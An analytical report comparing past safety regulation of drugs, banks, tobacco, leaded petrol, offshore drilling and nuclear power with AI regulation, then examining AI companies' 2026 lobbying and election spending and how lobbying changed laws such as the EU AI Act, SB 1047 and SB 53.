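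American regulators could stop a bank from paying dividends if it failed a test of how it would survive a recession, and in 2014 they rejected Citigroup's capital plan. Shareholders noticed this penalty immediately. The largest American banks raised their capital ratio from 5.5 percent in early 2009 to about 12 percent in 2016, adding more than $700 billion in capital. They could still use this money to make loans, unlike the money a carmaker spends on catalytic converters. But their shareholders had to bear more of the losses from risky lending, some of which had previously fallen on the public.

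The rules weakened as memories of the crisis faded. In 2018 Congress exempted banks with assets below $250 billion from many of the stricter requirements. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for such a change, failed in 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. That year regulators proposed raising capital requirements for the biggest banks by 19 percent. After the industry campaigned heavily against the proposal, regulators announced in 2024 that they would reduce the increase to 9 percent.

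### Tobacco, leaded petrol and offshore drilling

Good evidence that smoking caused lung cancer appeared in 1950. The tobacco companies responded by paying for research and advertisements that made the evidence seem uncertain. A 1965 law required a mild warning on American cigarette packets but stopped states from requiring a stronger one, which was an early use of preemption to protect an industry. Congress later excluded tobacco from general laws on dangerous products, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes.

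Lawsuits did more than regulators to hold tobacco companies accountable. They uncovered internal documents showing that the companies had known about the dangers of smoking, and in 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Smokers bore much of the cost, because the companies immediately raised prices by 45 cents a packet, which also discouraged smoking. Congress did not give the FDA authority over tobacco until 2009. Philip Morris, the market leader, supported the law, while rivals complained that its limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's position. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to 12 percent in 2022. But more than 20 million Americans died from smoking in the half century after the government's first major report on it in 1964.

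Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it made engines run better. In 1924 several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning. A government committee found no grounds for a ban but recommended more research. For about four decades, the industry paid for most of that research. No federal agency had clear authority to remove the additive.

The Clean Air Act reduced lead in petrol partly by accident. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so carmakers that had to install them needed unleaded petrol. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the reduction to 1974, when EPA rules required unleaded fuel in cars with converters. Health-based limits followed, despite lead producers' objections. In 1985 the EPA estimated that a further large cut would cost refineries about $600 million in 1986, or roughly half a cent per gallon of petrol. Between the late 1970s and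 about 1990, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent, mainly because petrol contained less lead.

The Minerals Management Service, which supervised American offshore drilling, could refuse permits but seldom used that power to demand much of companies. For almost two decades it considered requiring them to adopt a full safety management system, while the industry preferred a voluntary one. The agency could fine a company at most $35,000 a day for a violation, while a deepwater rig cost up to $1 million a day to run. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high for offshore workers in American waters as for those in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain had required operators to demonstrate that each platform was safe.

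The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil leaked from the well for 87 days. The disaster cost BP more than $65 billion. BP could pay, so it was not judgment-proof, but its managers had apparently misjudged the danger, and even full liability can't prevent that kind of mistake.

Afterwards the government stopped deepwater drilling for about five months, split up the agency and made safety management systems compulsory. It also refused new deepwater permits until companies could show they had equipment to cap a leaking well. Within three months of the explosion, four large oil companies had promised $1 billion for such equipment.

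### The dispute over nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. It released little radiation, but the public was alarmed and the owner lost a very expensive plant. Later that year, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants.

Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, including experienced staff from other plants, grade each site privately. The grades go to chief executives and influence insurance premiums. In 1987 federal regulators closed one of Philadelphia Electric's plants after finding operators asleep on duty, and a severe letter from the institute the next year helped to force out the company's leaders. The average American reactor produced about 56 percent of its maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent in 2002. Better management explains part of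 that rise. Serious incidents also became rarer.

Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied the institute, called the companies "hostages of each other", since an accident at one plant could close them all. But the institute also depended on the government, because companies knew that the federal regulator could shut a plant that ignored the institute's advice. Most of the electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they had little reason to hide good practices. AI developers also suffer when a rival causes a scandal, but they compete for the same customers and guard their methods.

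Critics blame safety rules for making new nuclear plants too expensive to build. Regulators did change requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work, and interest on loans accumulated during the delays. But costs were already rising quickly before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and utilities had already cancelled many orders as demand for electricity slowed. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that expenses such as engineering and supervision accounted for over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to keep radiation inside, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Costs fell in South Korea, which built similar reactors repeatedly.

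If regulation prevents a nuclear plant from opening, people may burn more coal instead. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. A regulator that counts only nuclear accidents would miss these deaths. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by ignoring the benefits of a model it delays, or the risk that people will use a less careful developer's model instead.

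### What the cases have in common

The table gives a rough judgement of whether six conditions held in each case. For tobacco, leaded petrol and drilling, the judgements apply to the years of delay. A regulator counts as "strong" if it had its own experts and enough money to use them.

| Case | Measurable hazard | Visible disaster | Power to stop sales or operations | Strong regulator | Safer option available | Firms that would gain |
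|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Car emissions, 1970–81 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Airbags, 1970–84 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| CFCs, 1985–90 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank capital after 2008 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nuclear power after 1979 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
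| Tobacco, 1954–98 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Leaded petrol, 1925–70 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Drilling before 2010 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Nine famous cases can't prove which conditions are necessary, especially since several of the conditions tend to occur together. But regulators with real power and expertise are more common among the successes, while successes and failures differ little in whether the hazard could be measured. For example, people could count deaths from smoking for decades before Congress let anyone regulate cigarettes.

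Safety rules are easier to enforce when regulators can measure the hazard. An inspector can measure exhaust in grams per mile, so a company that exceeds the limit has little room to dispute it. Bank regulation shows that an imperfect substitute can also work, since a capital ratio doesn't measure the chance of a crisis. No unit measures the danger of frontier AI, so its regulators would also need substitutes, such as checks on particular precautions. Even when a hazard can be measured, a company can design its product to pass the test, as Volkswagen did with exhaust emissions.

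Thalidomide, the banking crisis and Deepwater Horizon were visible disasters that weakened industries that had been resisting rules. However, Congress passed the 1970 exhaust limits without a single such disaster, after years of smog and growing public concern about the environment. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans was based on a theory rather than an actual disaster. Disasters also don't always lead to action, as the deaths of 1924 showed. AI has not yet caused a disaster comparable to thalidomide, so strict rules would need another source of support. Three Mile Island is an encouraging precedent because it frightened an industry into spending money on safety without killing large numbers of people.

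**Power to keep a product off the market.** The FDA could refuse to approve a drug, and the $10,000 fine for each car that broke emissions limits exceeded the car's price. The airbag rule and offshore drilling are exceptions because officials had this power but postponed using it. Tobacco is a different kind of exception, because lawsuits eventually cost the companies billions even though officials had no power to stop sales. In AI, neither California nor New York requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. New York's maximum fine for a repeated violation is $3 million, which is tiny compared with the value of a frontier release, whereas the fine per car could have taken away everything a carmaker earned.

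**Regulators have done better with their own experts and funding.** The EPA tested cars in its own laboratory, and the Federal Reserve pays for its bank examiners without a yearly vote in Congress. The offshore agency had too few inspectors who understood deepwater wells. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is a partial exception. She was determined and achieved a great deal with few resources, but she didn't have to discover the danger herself because the law let her wait until the company supplied better evidence. AI agencies have some capable testers, but without that legal advantage a small team would have to find the dangers itself.

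Companies found it hard to claim that a rule would destroy their business when a safer technology was within reach. Catalytic converters were nearly ready in 1970, and DuPont had identified possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s. In late 1972 Honda showed that its new engine could meet the original 1975 emissions limits without a converter, while larger American companies were asking for delays. AI developers already know how to improve computer security and run more tests, so governments could demand those things now. But nobody has a reliable method for keeping a much more capable model under control. Drug regulation is a useful exception because the FDA can reject a dangerous drug even if no safe alternative exists. The company must produce evidence of safety, and the public goes without the drug until it does.

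**Some companies stood to gain from the rules.** DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and carmakers needed unleaded petrol for catalytic converters. Insurers wanted airbags because they would reduce claims, and State Farm brought the airbag case that the Supreme Court decided in 1983. Banking is the main exception, since no bank stood to gain much from higher capital requirements. In AI, companies that sell audits or security could gain, as could developers that already test carefully. Maxwell and Briscoe suggest that environmentalists look for such allies, and AI safety campaigners could do the same. But DuPont supported a global limit on CFCs while fighting early deadlines and limits on its substitutes. An AI developer that supports regulation in general may likewise oppose particular clauses.

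### Speed and the size of the first disaster

Regulators in these industries had years to act. Almost three years passed between Kefauver's first hearings and his law, and 13 between the theory that CFCs destroy ozone and the Montreal Protocol. Carmakers got about five years' notice of the first exhaust limits, and Chen and colleagues report that they usually took five to seven years to plan a new car. The cars that reached the market were therefore still the kind that Congress had tried to regulate.

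Lead in petrol and CFCs came from a small number of factories throughout the long campaigns against them. AI changes much faster. If costs fall as quickly as Ball expects, a law that took as long as Kefauver's might still bind the few companies at the frontier, but by then thousands of others could have the capability it was meant to regulate.

A government could also set much shorter deadlines for AI than it did for cars, because a developer can add some safeguards to a model in weeks, while a carmaker has to rebuild a factory. The law would have to let a regulator update the technical requirements quickly. But the regulator could then postpone them quickly too, and postponements weakened the airbag rule.

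A more serious difference is the possible size of the first disaster. Thalidomide injured thousands of children and the 2008 crisis ruined millions of people financially, but governments survived both and could change the rules. Even the damage to the ozone layer was slow enough for companies to stop producing the chemicals responsible before the worst happened. If the first serious AI accident were irreversible, the kind of public pressure that produced the drug law would come too late.

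Governments would then have to act on smaller incidents, test results or scientific argument. Among these cases, the ban on CFCs in spray cans is the best precedent for acting on a theory, but it was unusually easy because pump sprays and other propellants were already available, many customers had stopped buying CFC sprays, and companies could keep selling CFCs for other uses. When the EPA tried in 1980 to extend the restrictions to uses with no cheap substitute, it made no progress until scientists found the ozone hole. A strict limit on frontier AI would resemble the 1980 attempt more than the spray-can ban, because it would restrict the developers' main product before the harm was visible.

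## The money and channels AI companies use to influence policy

Companies that expect a strict safety rule can oppose or reshape it long before a disaster makes voters demand one. Frontier developers were slow to start lobbying in Washington. According to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had no federal lobbyists four years earlier. By autumn 2026 all three were spending more on lobbying than ever, and AI companies and investors had put much larger sums into elections.

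### Federal lobbying in 2026

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table shows this spending in millions of dollars. The figures for the first half of the year come from Issue One, which campaigns against money's influence in politics, and the first-quarter figures come from Tech Oversight, another campaign group. Infobae gives the third-quarter amounts for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's. For Google and Microsoft, the last column shows their usual spending according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

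| Company | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 4.1 | 5.3 | Google usually above 3 |
| Microsoft | 2.6 | 3.0 | Usually 2 or more |
| Nvidia | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Meta spent almost three times as much on lobbying as Anthropic in the third quarter, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists trade, privacy, digital taxes and online safety among the concerns of the largest technology companies. The gap in spending on AI lobbying alone may therefore be much smaller.

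Even the specialist AI companies lobby on many issues. In the third quarter Anthropic lobbied on child safety, export controls and a bill to make data centre developers pay for the electricity their centres use. OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. This protection could help developers warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it could also make it easier for them to cooperate against their customers.

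The six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, up from the 307 that Fortune (2026) reported for the first. Groups concerned with AI risk or civil rights spend far less, typically in the low six figures a year, according to Truthout. Anthropic spends several times that amount in one quarter.

### What the filings leave out

American law lets companies choose how to calculate their lobbying costs. Anthropic and OpenAI use the definition in the lobbying law, while Nvidia uses one from tax law. The tax definition includes both lobbying state legislatures and running campaigns that urge the public to contact politicians, but it covers fewer federal officials. Nvidia reported only about $40,000 more than Anthropic in the third quarter, which is too small a gap to show that Nvidia did more federal lobbying, given the different definitions.

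Totals also vary by source. Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported third-quarter amounts that add up to $5.79 million, but POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts their combined spending at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Those methods make the three amounts hard to compare, but they don't explain why POGO's total is higher than their sum. POGO may have included other payments, such as fees to outside lobbying firms.

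The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* reports that Google spent $3.57 million on lobbying in the second quarter. Issue One's figure for Alphabet in the same quarter is much higher, at $5.3 million, probably because it includes the parent company's other subsidiaries.

Lobbying filings name the bills and subjects that a company lobbied on, but they don't have to include which side it took or how much it spent on each. If a lobbyist earns $100,000 for work on AI, tax and immigration, outsiders can't tell how much of that was for AI, so any total for AI lobbying is partly guesswork. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

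Some influence never appears in lobbying filings. A former senator who spends 15 percent of her time for a client lobbying doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, because the threshold is 20 percent. Companies also don't report their election spending or their grants to universities as lobbying. Issue One notes that the heads of Meta and Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen received seats on a White House advisory council on AI. Such a seat may give a company more influence than another million dollars of lobbying, though officials can have good reasons to want these people's advice.

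### Leading the Future and Public First

A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Two networks of super PACs and related groups fought over AI policy in the November 2026 midterm elections.

The network Leading the Future wants light federal regulation of AI. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) lists among its early donors the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Its affiliate Build American AI announced a $10 million ad campaign for a single federal rule that would override state laws. Scripps News later put the network's funds at $125 million.

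Public First supports candidates who want stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up its super PACs to oppose Leading the Future. Before the election, Scripps News reported that Public First Action, the group at the centre of the network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That $40 million is about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

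The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit. Public First supplied its own spending total.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it supported | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". By these figures, he was wrong, since the side that wanted more regulation spent more, although Leading the Future had raised more. Elon Musk, whose companies include the frontier developer xAI, spent far more than either network. He put more than $445 million into the election, though AI rules are only one of his political interests.

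Estimates of the industry's total election spending vary because some include money that has only been promised. Quartz (2026) reported that the AI industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs by July, while Tech Oversight's estimate in the spring was $190 million. A group can promise money to frighten opponents and then spend much less.

Public First's spending deserves the same scrutiny as Leading the Future's. One of its winning candidates, Scott Wiener, wrote California's SB 53 and can now help write federal rules for Anthropic, one of the network's largest donors. He supported AI regulation long before Public First existed, so the group probably chose him for his views rather than changing them. But many of Leading the Future's candidates could say the same about their support for light regulation. Public First also helped Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House Democratic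 commission on AI, win a close primary. Anthropic could benefit from her goodwill even if the support never changes how she votes.

Both networks also include nonprofits that generally don't have to name their donors. Anthropic announced its support for Public First Action, but voters can't be sure who else is funding either network.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future made him its first target and spent about $8 million against him, mostly through a committee called Think Big. Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 and blamed AI "oligarchs".

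Bores might have lost even without the $8 million spent against him, and his allies in Public First spent almost twice as much. His defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of his AI law, since one of the advertisements against him attacked his earlier work at Palantir.

The campaign could still influence politicians elsewhere. A state legislator thinking about sponsoring an AI safety bill now knows that a group might spend millions against her if she later runs for Congress. The cryptocurrency industry had already used this method in 2024, when its super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter's Senate campaign in California.

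But the warning also hurt Leading the Future. The race mobilised supporters of AI safety, and many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations. He had given $25 million earlier in the year and dropped plans to give another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. In November, voters elected both Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had led the work on Colorado's AI law. Their wins may reassure legislators who worry about ending up like Bores.

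### Why a high win rate proves little

About 85 percent of Leading the Future's candidates won, compared with 59 percent of Public First's. This doesn't show that Leading the Future spent its money better, because it supported many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI. If a group supported 40 candidates who each had a 98 percent chance of winning and eight who each had a 50 percent chance, about 43 of the 48 would win on average even if the group's advertisements had no effect.

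Public First's result is also weak evidence. If it had chosen 17 evenly matched races and its money had made no difference, it would still have had about a 31 percent chance of winning ten or more. A better test would compare each result with forecasts made before the spending began, and account for the other side's spending and any later news that changed voters' minds.

Donors may support a candidate who is almost certain to win because the money can earn them goodwill or a meeting, and a friendly legislator can help stop a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman stressed after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

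Spending on a candidate doesn't guarantee that they will support the donors' positions or win. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, called for federal "guardrails". The group also spent over $4.1 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though her party usually wins the state easily.

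The actions of the new members of Congress will be the best evidence of influence. Researchers could compare their votes and amendments with the positions they held before receiving any help. Even then, voters may influence members more than donors do. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good.

### Meta's committees in the states

Meta has concentrated its election spending on the states, which have passed most American AI laws. In 2025 it launched a committee for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, which promised "tens of millions" of dollars for state candidates who support the industry. By February 2026 Meta had set aside $65 million for state elections, according to *The New York Times*.

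Money may have more effect in state races than in federal ones. A million dollars is a small part of the spending in a typical US Senate race, but it can be more than a candidate for a state legislature raises in total. Voters also know less about state candidates, so an advertisement may be one of the few things they hear about a candidate. Meta doesn't have to win every race, because a bill can fail if a few members of one committee oppose it.

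Meta says it aims to support California candidates who prefer AI innovation to strict regulation. But Meta has other disputes with the states, including over social media rules, so it might fund a candidate for reasons that have little to do with frontier AI.

### Lobbying in Brussels

Companies that lobby the European Union declare their yearly lobbying costs in a public register. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the entries of 733 digital companies and associations, which came to €151 million a year, about a third more than in 2023. Meta declared €10 million, the most of any company. As in Washington, the figures are self-reported and cover lobbying on many subjects besides AI.

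The register also shows whom senior officials meet. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Companies and trade associations took part in 84 of them, civil society groups in 12 and academics in one. The Commission needs to talk to an industry to write rules for it, but officials who meet businesses seven times as often as civil society groups are likely to learn much more about the costs of a rule than about the harm it might prevent. The count doesn't show what anyone asked for.

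Industry representatives had also made up half of an earlier expert group that advised the Commission on "trustworthy AI", according to a report cited in *Big Tech Companies Impact on Research at the Faculty of Information Technology* (2022). The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, complained in 2019 that its guidelines no longer contained "red lines" for uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The final version called them "critical concerns" instead.

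### Think tanks, universities and advisers

Politicians often get information from people who seem independent of the industry. Prominent American think tanks, including the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, list technology companies among their donors. They usually report donations in broad ranges rather than exact sums, so an outsider can't calculate how much the industry gives or how much of that money pays for work on AI.

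AI companies also fund universities. In 2025 OpenAI promised a group of research institutions $50 million in grants, computing power and access to its models. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied AI professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those who disclosed their funding had received support from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of science.

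The comparison is useful as a warning, but accepting a grant doesn't prove bias. Companies may give money to researchers who already agree with them, and many AI researchers need computing power that only companies can provide. Funding can also influence which questions researchers study without changing their answers. If a developer pays for ten studies of how AI raises productivity and none of how models escape human control, officials can be badly informed about AI's risks even if the researchers report every result honestly.

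People worried about AI risk also fund advice to government officials. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was supporting AI fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. The fellows gave officials technical help that was hard to find elsewhere, but officials needed to know who was funding it, just as they would have if the funder were Meta.

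### What research has found about industry influence

The interviews by Wei and colleagues suggest that lobbying is only part of the industry's influence. Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems officials pay attention to, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence over academics in 10. But the researchers showed each interviewee a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers.

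Most interviewees thought the industry had not yet captured American AI policy, but they were interviewed in January and February 2024, before either super PAC network existed. None of the interviewees worked for a developer at the time, and the researchers found some through personal referrals, so the group may not represent AI policy experts as a whole. The interviews also produced 14 different goals for AI regulation, and without more agreement about what the public interest is, it is hard to show that a policy goes against it.

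Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reach a more alarming conclusion from news coverage. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 articles published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 examples. The most common included claims that regulation stifles innovation, and breaches or disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

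These examples show how companies argue and behave, but not whether the companies changed a policy. A company that says a rule will stifle innovation may be right, and a copyright dispute may have nothing to do with influencing a regulator. Journalists also prefer to cover conflict over routine cooperation, so their articles aren't a representative sample of what companies do. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* quotes a comment that the study's findings can't establish that attempts at capture cause people to lose democratic influence.

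Public comments leave a better record. US agencies must usually invite written comments before issuing a rule, and a company with many experts could overwhelm officials with technical comments. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited and tested the model's accuracy on documents they had labelled by hand.

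Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations included 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did. Some of the industry's evidence may therefore reach officials through trade associations.

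Businesses were also not unusual in citing their own work. Just 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations.

Tran and colleagues measured what officials received but not how they used it. Their sample excluded proposals that never led to a government response. It also excluded attachments shorter than two pages, which came mostly from individuals. A company that has already explained its position in a private meeting may see less need to cite evidence in public. Tran and colleagues describe other research which found that businesses and other well-resourced commenters have disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time.

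### Does safety advocacy serve the leading companies?

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fears of advanced AI. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

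A large developer could exaggerate the dangers of AI, as Sacks described, to get rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Anthropic would also gain an advantage if the law required precautions that it already took and its larger rivals didn't.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He added that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its main duties. The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, but a rule could still favour Anthropic over other large developers such as Meta or Google. For example, strict rules on who may download a model's weights would hurt companies that publish their weights more than they would hurt Anthropic, which keeps its own private.

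A broader charge is that companies talk about safety to avoid binding rules. Tran and colleagues cite Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer governments towards voluntary standards that suit the industry. If Yew and Judge are right, a company could delay regulation with the same warnings that Sacks thinks Anthropic uses to obtain it.

AI companies' requests for regulation give Sacks some support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, a rule that could keep out new competitors. Two years later, however, he told senators that a European-style system of prior approval would be "disastrous". OpenAI may have changed its mind about the risks or about its own interests, but it stopped asking for a licence that would protect it.

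Most of the other evidence suggests that companies want weaker rules. Leading the Future and Meta have spent heavily to support candidates who favour light regulation, and the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak rules than about barriers to competition. Ball adds that large technology companies have more often used existing rules to their advantage than asked for new ones to keep out rivals.

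People who allege regulatory capture can have interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these claims from companies and investors who would benefit from less regulation. Sacks was a venture capitalist with many investments in technology companies. Anthropic has investors too, but financial interests don't make his accusation or its warnings false.

Anthropic's positions on particular rules are better evidence of its motives than anyone's guesses. It supported SB 53, but the law required little new from it because it already published a safety framework. Its draft federal bill would give officials only a narrow power to stop a model and would override some state laws. That is more lenient than one might expect from a company trying to crush its rivals with regulation, or from one that considers AI a possible catastrophe. Anthropic could most convincingly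 show that it takes the risk seriously and isn't using regulation against rivals by supporting a strict duty that it doesn't yet meet and that its competitors could meet more cheaply.

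## What lobbying changed in AI laws and bills

The drafts of a bill show what changed but not why. The best evidence that lobbying caused a change is a company's letter asking for it, followed by a new draft that makes it and a legislator's statement of where the idea came from. A change that merely suits a company that opposed the bill is weaker evidence, because legislators may have had their own doubts about the bill.

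In the table, "blocked" means a measure did not become law. "Weakened" means it lost duties or penalties or took effect later. "Reshaped" means its design changed but the measure did not clearly become weaker overall.

| Measure | Outcome | Evidence that lobbying caused it |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Reshaped, then passed despite opposition | Moderate |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Weakened by delay in 2026 | Moderate |
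| California's SB 1047 | Weakened, then blocked by a veto | Strong for the amendments, moderate for the veto |
| California's SB 53 | Passed despite opposition, without audits | Weak for the loss of audits |
| New York's RAISE Act | Weakened before signing | Moderate |
| Colorado's AI Act | Weakened by replacement | Moderate |
| Utah's HB 286 | Blocked | Strong for the White House, weak for companies |
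| Connecticut's SB 5 | Passed despite opposition | The industry's request for a veto failed |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Blocked | Moderate, for the ban's opponents |
| FRONTIER Act | Reshaped, still pending | Strong for the July changes |

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act in April 2021 regulated AI by its use, such as hiring or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. By 2022 EU legislators were considering whether to class these models as high-risk regardless of their use. OpenAI sent officials a paper that year arguing that GPT-3, then its best-known model, was not high-risk in itself. *Time* magazine obtained the paper and reported in June 2023 that the European Parliament's version had left out the high-risk wording and given developers a shorter list of duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied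 in the same direction, so OpenAI's paper may not have been decisive.

The shorter list nearly disappeared too. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules, with no penalties at first. Two young developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had warned that binding rules would hold them back. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. But the three governments might have wanted to protect their national champions even without being lobbied.

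They lost most of the argument, as the agreement reached that December put binding duties on general-purpose models and heavier duties on those above the compute threshold. But developers got a code of practice they can use to show they comply, and models with openly published weights are exempt from some of the paperwork.

The dispute then moved to the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in 2025 that developers had their own workshops with the experts drafting it, while most of the roughly 1,000 participants had much less chance to speak. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess to a list of optional ones. Access to the drafters doesn't prove that developers caused this change. Meta refused to sign even the final version, so the industry evidently didn't get everything it wanted.

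In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act's main duties, for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission publicly refused. Four months later it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026 and moved most duties on high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI built into products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The companies therefore got a delay of 12 to 16 months for high-risk uses, but no similar pause for general-purpose models. European standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that companies needed to comply, which gave officials a reason to delay unrelated to lobbying.

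### From SB 1047 to SB 53 in California

The clearest case of a company changing a frontier AI bill is Anthropic's work on SB 1047, which Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued a developer before any harm occurred, and a new state office would have overseen the rules.

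Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. The company asked them to drop the new office and to limit the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had happened. In August a committee removed the office and allowed civil penalties only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener said the changes responded to Anthropic's proposals, though he had not accepted all of them. Dario Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

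Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress and many investors asked Newsom to veto the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his own AI company. Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. Like the companies, he also warned that it could harm innovation. His objection to covering only the largest models is unlikely to have been his main reason, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Industry pressure is a plausible explanation for the veto, but so are opposition from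 senior Democrats and his preference for a law that required less of developers.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed the expert group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener built SB 53 around the transparency the group recommended, and left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its broad duty to prevent catastrophic harm. The experts gave him an independent reason to write a milder bill, though he also knew what Newsom had rejected.

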